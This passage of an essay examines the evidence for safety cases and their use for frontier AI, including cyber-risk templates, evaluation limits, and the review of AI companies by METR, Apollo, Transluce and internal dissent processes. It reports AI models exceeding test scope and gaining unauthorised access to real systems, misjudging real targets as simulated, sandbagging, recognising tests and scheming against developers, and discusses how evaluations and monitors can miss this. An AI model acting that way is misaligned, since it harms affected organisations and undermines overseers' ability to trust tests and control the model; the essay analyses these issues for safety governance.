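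Using these examples against safety cases also applies a double standard, because SUBSAFE and aviation are before-and-after comparisons with no comparison group, just like the North Sea. Aircraft also got better engines, and airlines had a strong commercial reason to improve safety because frightened customers didn't fly. The examples show that an industry can become very safe without safety cases, but not that it would have been less safe with them.

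### Weak regulators

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico led Americans to consider copying the British system. Hopkins writes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that the presidential commission on the disaster strongly recommended a risk-based approach specific to each facility. Leveson helped write the commission's report but had reservations about its support for safety cases.

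In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that the United States should not adopt the British regime because, as Sujan and colleagues report, its regulator did not have adequate resources. A regulator without the resources to challenge safety cases has to take the companies' word for much of what the cases contain.

An underfunded regulator will enforce detailed rules badly too. But a shortage of money and staff probably damages a safety case regime more, because judging an argument is harder than checking a guard rail.

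Wilkinson largely agrees with the premise. He says regulators in Britain and Australia appeared to have higher status and better pay than those in the United States, at least in the past. In 2021 HSE assessed 57 offshore safety cases, but it also carried out 114 inspections and raised 752 instances of non-compliance. The British record therefore reflects safety cases combined with frequent inspection. A country that adopted only safety cases should not expect the same results, even if the North Sea's improvement was entirely due to its regulatory system.

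### Better than what?

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for safety cases poor and warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, since few safety methods have better evidence behind them and good reasons can justify using a method before anyone has tested it properly. They want researchers to ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how, instead of asking whether safety cases work.

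This is a better question, because a safety case always has some effect, if only by taking money and time from other safety work. The existing evidence on it is limited. HSE's records are good evidence that a competent reviewer can use a safety case to get dangerous faults fixed. The interviews make it plausible that some safety case authors find faults themselves. Accident and leak records are enough to reject a claim that the North Sea became much more dangerous after 1993, but not to show that safety cases caused the improvement. None of these sources compares safety cases with a well-run alternative on similar systems.

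Whether safety cases make systems safer may depend on how unfamiliar the system is. Habli and colleagues discuss the McDermid Square, a diagram on which both the argument and the evidence need to be more extensive when the problem and its solution are new. The two of Cheng's interviewees with the most experience of assurance cases similarly said that such cases fill a gap when no rules exist yet. If that is right, safety cases should add little for a familiar product with a mature standard and much more for a new one. But new products also have the shortest accident records, which would make this larger benefit harder to measure.

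Habli and colleagues sketch a study of this idea using aircraft software. Engineers would assure a system with a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, or the documents that the existing software standard requires. Researchers would first check how well the engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to a hazard, then count the safety events the software caused over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous and clearer argument would make very little difference for one possible system, wheel-braking software on an ordinary airliner, but would reduce the number of events for another, software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport by itself. They add that too much formality might backfire by making the argument harder for people to discuss.

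They admit that the full study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it. They consider observational studies more feasible. In these, a researcher could record which hazards a team already knew about, which it discovered while writing the safety case, and whether anybody changed the design as a result. Even a few such studies could show, for example, that teams look seriously for hazards only when they expect a regulator to read the case closely.

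## Whether an adequate safety argument can be made for frontier AI

If safety cases help most with unfamiliar products, frontier AI models should be good candidates for them, but their unfamiliarity also makes it hard to write a sound safety argument about them.

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four kinds of argument a developer could make that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even without safeguards (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that it is safe (deference).

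*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discussed how companies and regulators might use such arguments. Several developers already had safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model reaches a certain level in one of them. A company can follow its framework even if those levels are badly chosen. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why a model below those levels is safe enough.

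Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases suited the AI industry because it changes too fast for detailed rules, its few developers can afford the work, and those developers know much more about their models than regulators do. But that gap in knowledge may also lead regulators to miss a flaw in a long argument.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body then called the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since published safety case templates and sketches, which set out the form of an argument without claiming that any particular model is safe.

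### A template for cyber risk

One of these templates is for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose this kind of argument, called an inability argument, for *Safety case template for frontier AI* because it was the simplest and best understood. Developers were already relying on it, often without writing it down.

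The claim in the template is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limit for that risk. Buhl and colleagues had sketched an example limit, in which the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below 1 in 10 million per year. Goemans and colleagues thought that tying test results to such a figure would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet achieve. Leaving it out was sensible, because testing reveals little about rare failures.

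The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can list conventional attacks and test whether the model helps with them. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring and emergency shutdown, as in the argument that Barrett and colleagues tried to score. The two categories cover every possible attack only because "novel" means anything that isn't conventional, so all the dangers the developer failed to foresee fall in the part of the argument without tests.

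For conventional attacks, the developer describes who might attack, what they would target, and how. In the template's main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest ways to do serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

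The testers can't let volunteers attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find text hidden in a computer system. They also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. In an invented example, non-experts solve 10 per cent of the exercises that way and apprentices solve 40 per cent, while non-experts with the model solve 25 per cent. The model clearly helps non-experts, but they still do worse than apprentices without it, so the result doesn't contradict the claim.

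| What the developer claims | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It would catch a novel attack in time | Monitoring; plans for revising the safety case and withdrawing the model | Harm comes too quickly; withdrawing the model costs too much money |
| It has considered the easiest ways to do serious harm | Earlier research; outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
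| A model that does badly in the exercises would be little use to a real attacker | Experiments with people; expert estimates | Testers choose exercises that the model does badly on; separate scores miss how skills combine |
| The scores reflect the model's full ability | Records of how the testers tried to improve the scores; independent review | Attackers know a better method or have better training data |

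The third row involves the same kind of step as moving from the test rig to the pipeline in the valve case. Goemans and colleagues write the assumption down as a claim that needs evidence, which the valve's author did not do. They give no evidence for some other assumptions, including that they have identified every important reason a score might be too low. They also state that the template "does not guarantee safety".

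### How the argument expires

Suppose someone connects the same model to better software tools six months after release, and non-experts now solve 45 per cent of the exercises with it. The claim has become false, even though the model hasn't changed and all the original test reports are accurate.

A developer can leave a margin for this. In the example Buhl and colleagues sketch, the margin covers a year of expected improvement in prompts and tools, as well as some further training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. But the size of the margin depends on a forecast. The 15 points between 25 and 40 per cent would last more than a year if scores rose by one point a month, but less than four months if they rose by four points a month.

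New models are a bigger problem for inability arguments. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that models would eventually become too capable for such arguments, and for cyber risk the leading models seem to have reached that point. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the company's critical threshold for cyber abilities. Such a model would presumably do well in exercises meant for apprentices. According to *Safety*, a page in OpenAI's newsroom, the company launched a product called GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. A developer that sells a model for its cybersecurity skills can hardly use an inability argument for cyber risk.

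The developer then has to argue for control, trustworthiness or deference. These arguments may be difficult to make and require a lot of computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that these arguments had no well-established methods or real-world testing behind them. Developers would also need them only once models were more dangerous, since the best-understood argument is available only for models that cannot do much harm.

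A control argument about misuse also has to hold against people who are trying to defeat it. Unlike a physical hazard such as sand in a valve, an attacker who fails to get past a model's safeguards will try something else. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers have traditionally treated safety cases and security cases as separate subjects. Experience with oil platforms and aircraft is therefore only a partial guide to writing safety cases for AI.

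### Weak links in the evidence

A model may get a low score because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Goemans and colleagues say the most thorough testers would try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. They would stop only when more effort brought little improvement. But after release, thousands of people can look for a better method, and some governments may have private collections of software vulnerabilities to train the model on. The template therefore sets a cautious threshold, which uses up some of the margin that also has to cover future improvements.

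A model could also do badly on tests on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They saw fine-tuning as a partial safeguard, because a model could probably resist it only after a sudden jump in ability. Testers might notice such a jump by comparing the model with its predecessors. But fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability if the training examples are poor.

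Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for arguments that a model will behave well. Suppose testers run 100 trials and see no harmful actions. If the trials represent real use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model would act harmfully less than about 3 per cent of the time. But if the model recognises 90 of the trials as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other ten provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not. The testers may not know which ten those are, and with so few trials the 3 per cent limit rises to about 26 per cent.

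Developers also have little evidence beyond the model's observed behaviour. An engineer can calculate the force of a valve's spring without using the test rig, but even AI developers don't understand in detail how their models work, as Buhl and colleagues note. Someone who wants a second line of support for an AI safety case may have to run more tests, which are likely to share the weaknesses of the first ones. Buhl and colleagues hoped that research on models' internal workings would eventually help, but thought it was too early to tell.

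It is also hard to know when a list of dangers is complete, because people can use these models for almost anything. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

### The 2026 incidents

Test results also depend on whether the test conditions were what everyone thought. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, then searched its own records.

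Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models had also been online. In August, the company found that set, which contained an incident from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

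An author would typically put a statement like "The test environment has no internet connection" in a context box, and a reviewer would accept it. A safety case written in the spring of 2026 could have relied on these tests, with sound logic and genuine reports, and still been wrong about the test conditions. But a careful author might have made the statement a claim that needed evidence, which would have given somebody a reason to check the network.

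How much the mistake matters depends on the argument. An inability argument might still hold, because internet access would probably make the model's scores too high, not too low. A control argument that relied on the model being isolated would fail.

In addition to blaming the network, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

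AISI had an incident of its own in July, but its testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

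AISI researchers then recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

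This is a problem for trustworthiness arguments that rely on asking a model what it should do. An author could easily collect thousands of reassuring answers, but a model that behaves badly might give the same ones, so the answers would be as uninformative as the valve's closures in clean gas.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Otherwise, a safety case author could dismiss almost any bad result by arguing that the model would have acted differently in real life.

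The testers had switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and asked it to break into a simulated network, so the figure of nine in 43 is not an estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use. But even without the exact rate, a developer can see that a model's stated judgement can be a poor guide to what it does.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were more aware of being tested. Better training would support a claim that the models are trustworthy, but if they were more aware of being tested, their good results are weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests.

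### Hazard analysis before release

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. In their view, most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because testers could not find anything badly wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of that work.

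They want developers to identify hazards at the start, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and keep a record of what remains. Their example is a model that might help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Its training data contain relevant information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer can train the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. This does not always work, so the developer can add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk or paying to reduce it further.

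They also criticise the cyber template's treatment of novel attacks. The claim that the model poses no such risk rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument matters because a written plan for taking a model offline doesn't show that the company could do so quickly enough.

Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if AI developers don't adopt those industries' methods. The point is fair, although there is little evidence that safety cases work in those industries. Habli himself co-wrote the earlier paper that called this evidence poor.

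Some of the AI literature had anticipated this criticism. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers should begin a safety case while designing a model, use it to look for gaps during training, and keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but think the literature covers it too briefly. Their criticism does apply to the cyber template, which was written specifically for release decisions.

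A harder problem is that hazard analysis depends on knowing how a design decision affects a hazard. Engineers can calculate how well a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike, but nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a model's tendency to deceive people. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods used in other fields may not work for AI. Developers who follow their advice would probably make better decisions during training but still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

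It is also unclear how to decide which risks are acceptable. Risk assessments normally combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction appears infinite. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. That doesn't obviously solve the problem, because almost no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing extinction.

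Developers have started to extend safety cases to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it believes structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the documentation should cover the model's training, containment and behavioural monitoring. OpenAI also wants to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and to have a plan for pausing training if a newly discovered problem could invalidate the safety case. This answers part of the criticism, because a developer can still change a model during training.

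### Safety cases or risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases in time. He has put the chance of success below 20 per cent if a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. Success here means a thorough argument that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps less than 0.25 per cent.

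His main worry is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. He could imagine the evidence lowering the probability of scheming only to about 3 per cent, even if research went well. Other measures would then have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent. He thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that safeguards could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a price a company could bear. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how far good test results could fall short of a strict safety target.

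In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt recommends that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Each report would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Independent experts would review it and check that the company hadn't removed anything important before publication. The report would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

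Greenblatt thinks that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety would have bad "epistemic effects", distorting their thinking. Leveson made the same objection to safety cases in other industries. Greenblatt expects the effect to be worse in AI because a company that failed to make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, while pressing the researchers to make the case look as good as possible. His risk report resembles Haddon-Cave's risk case, but it covers the whole company rather than one system.

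Greenblatt also gives a serious argument against his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. The conclusion of a risk report might then be that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to proceed. If the company had to make a safety case instead, the same evidence would lead to the conclusion that it cannot show its model is safe.

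He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would persuade anyone to take strong action. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where outsiders could criticise it.

One reader replied that renaming the document would not make employees much more willing to write about extreme dangers. That seems partly right, because the commercial pressure would be the same, but a report that must list incidents is harder to fill with only good news. Another reader, replying to *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, pointed out that safety cases would be quite different if someone evaluated them and could stop a company's research. Greenblatt's pessimism depends largely on assuming that nobody will have that power.

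Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They regard Greenblatt's complaint as a version of their own criticism of AI safety cases. Their response defends the method better than companies' likely use of it, because Greenblatt is predicting what developers will do under competitive pressure, and the York paper offers no evidence that they would make a proper safety case.

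Collecting evidence does not remove the need for an argument either. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and if the report has 200 pages of findings but no conclusion, that person has to work out what the findings imply.

### An aspiration for now

Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases for AI, wrote in 2024 that decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods were more robust. They warned that doing so earlier could lead to unreliable or biased conclusions that people trusted too much. They still wanted developers to start writing safety cases, because practice would improve the methods.

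This advice is consistent but hard to follow. If a company spends months on a safety case and then releases the model, employees and customers will probably assume the safety case justified the release, even if the company calls the safety case experimental.

Buhl and colleagues did see one immediate use for safety cases. If nobody can write an adequate one for a sufficiently advanced model, the developer should not deploy it. A failed attempt would be useful only if the company were willing to delay a release because of it.

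In September 2026, OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said they were hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of AI capability. OpenAI wants to use safety cases, so its admission is a good reason to treat current documents as draft arguments.

An adequate argument may be easier to make for a narrower use, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. A developer that can't show a model is safe for anyone to use for any purpose might be able to show that 50 employees can safely use it for translation for six months on computers with no internet connection, though someone would still have to verify that the computers are offline. But companies have a commercial interest in releasing models widely, so they will often want to make the broader claim, which is much harder to support.

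## Who checks the safety arguments of AI companies

An operator in the British North Sea cannot start up a new platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. In the United States, a company can train or release a frontier model without that approval, and the people who check its safety arguments are mostly its own employees, along with a few outsiders it has invited.

### Dissent reports and vetoes at OpenAI

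OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe a multi-step review for reinforcement learning runs. As Bu reports them, the team training the model writes the safety case. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

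The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's complaint about authors who only look for support. The training team still wants to show that its run is safe, but a colleague now has the job of arguing the opposite, much like the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The leaders also read an objection and a reply, which are easier to judge than a long argument with no visible weak points.

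A lot depends on who writes the dissent. Bu's wording could mean someone on another team or another member of the same team. A member of the same team knows the system better but probably shares the team's assumptions and deadline. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a dissenter who also assumed the test machines were offline would have had nothing to object to.

The vetoes are a bigger change, because a head of safety with a veto can stop a training run even if everyone else wants to go ahead. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

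Several vetoes may still add less protection than they seem. Suppose each of three leaders has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they judge the case independently, all three miss the flaw one time in eight. But busy executives may rely on the dissent report, so that they all spot the flaw if it is in the report and all miss it otherwise. If the report includes the flaw half the time, all three miss it half the time, and three vetoes protect no better than one.

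Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and some of them are responsible for the research they are judging. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a 2026 reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. A safety manager in that structure who blocks a run is blocking the boss's project. Bu reports that OpenAI wants to count the safety case and the response to any incident in senior leaders' performance reviews, which should help. But a delayed run sets back a research leader immediately, while a flaw that everyone missed may not be discovered for a year.

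Under one of the rules, training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, so nobody has to stand up to a boss to pause it. Somebody could still acknowledge the alert and carry on. OpenAI also wants to store records of what its models did in a form nobody can alter, so that an investigator can later check the claims in the safety case.

The guidelines give some outsiders access to the safety cases. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see them, and auditors should get enough access to verify their contents, but Bu mentions no veto for either. OpenAI was still implementing the steps when it published them, so it is too early to know whether a leader would veto an important run.

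### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began reviewing these reports in 2025. That October, it agreed with the pilot report's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning.

METR had much deeper access to Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there between 12 August and 29 October. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, over five times what a quick audit of the documents behind a large air traffic safety case would take. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the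 use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

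Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer with only the public version could have checked every sentence in that passage without finding an error.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

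METR's own measurement was uncertain too. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The evidence was too weak to say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two, which is a good reason for the public version to have mentioned the doubt.

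Readers cannot check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI development, but a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference.

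METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, even though METR says much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Greenwell's two readers mostly found different faults, so one careful outside reviewer is a useful but limited check, and the redactions prevent most other people from acting as a second reviewer.

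METR can comment on a risk report but cannot reject it, though its comments may carry some weight. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

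### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Later that month OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. But if the flaw is in a safety argument, the public might learn of it only after the company has acted on the argument.

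OpenAI announced the assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the terms for each of the four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on talking to employees and on publishing what they say |
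| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests and monitors may have missed | The first phase concentrates on this one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

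The work itself looks valuable. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These could serve as the main branches of a safety case, but they are not independent. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred, so a reviewer should probably start with the claim that the reasoning would be detectable.

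Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can read models' raw reasoning, many past transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The work started in early December and will last six weeks.

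OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which may matter more because a company's unreleased models are often its most capable. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in an internal one, its public report could be accurate and still entirely reassuring, because it would leave out the internal result. The full findings would go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee can delay a release, which neither Transluce nor the other assessors can do.

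Many safety researchers thought these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

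OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Von Arx is right that talking to employees matters. They "tell you what you're missing", she said, and the engineers who knew the Nimrod best could have told QinetiQ about the hot pipe. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish anything based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. An engineer's remark that a supposedly isolated test machine had an internet connection would still be very useful, because Apollo could check the network. A remark about how a decision was reached would be harder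 to confirm. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being required to. He also thought the arrangement with Goodfire looked a lot like contract work, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. One of Apollo's founding members, Mikita Balesni, later worked at OpenAI. Few people have the skills for this work, so such ties are hard to avoid. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can reduce the problem but won't increase the number of qualified people.

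### Staff who disagree

Balesni was no longer at OpenAI when Apollo's team arrived. Around early October 2026, within about a week of publishing its guidelines on dissent reports, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without following its procedures, according to Jiqizhixin's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

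The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while OpenAI investigated how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says he followed the policies in place at the time, which OpenAI was still writing. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior people supported the work.

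Wang's case was different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Nothing in either side's account suggests that OpenAI dismissed her because of what she wrote in a safety case.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers could have followed the working norms of the time while breaking a rule that the company later applied strictly. OpenAI also has good reasons to protect some information, since a leaked description of its security could help an attacker.

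Whoever is right, the dismissals could make reviews worse. An engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator, and isn't sure which rule they broke, will probably say less to the next evaluator and may write a milder dissent report. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would take little effort. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside auditors' access. The terms announced six weeks later were narrower than Altman's promise, but that doesn't show that the dismissals were the reason.

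They warn in their letter that models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor, and that companies should not make changes that worsen this while they rely on such monitoring for safety. If they are right, Apollo's claim about detectability may be true this winter but false for a model trained next year.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned at about the same time. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He mainly objected to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety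 measures.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants. His complaint suggests that OpenAI's way of working fits poorly with safety cases, which should come before anyone uses a system. Managers who expect to learn from failures may see less need for a reviewer to find them beforehand, and may give that reviewer less time.

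OpenAI also reorganised the people who might review safety cases, a change it called streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Specialists spread across other teams may have more influence on everyday decisions, but they would probably find it harder to disagree as a group. Even so, 394 employees raised concerns together by signing a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A petition can draw attention to a general worry, but it can't replace a reviewer who has time to examine a particular safety case in detail.

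### What law and agreements require

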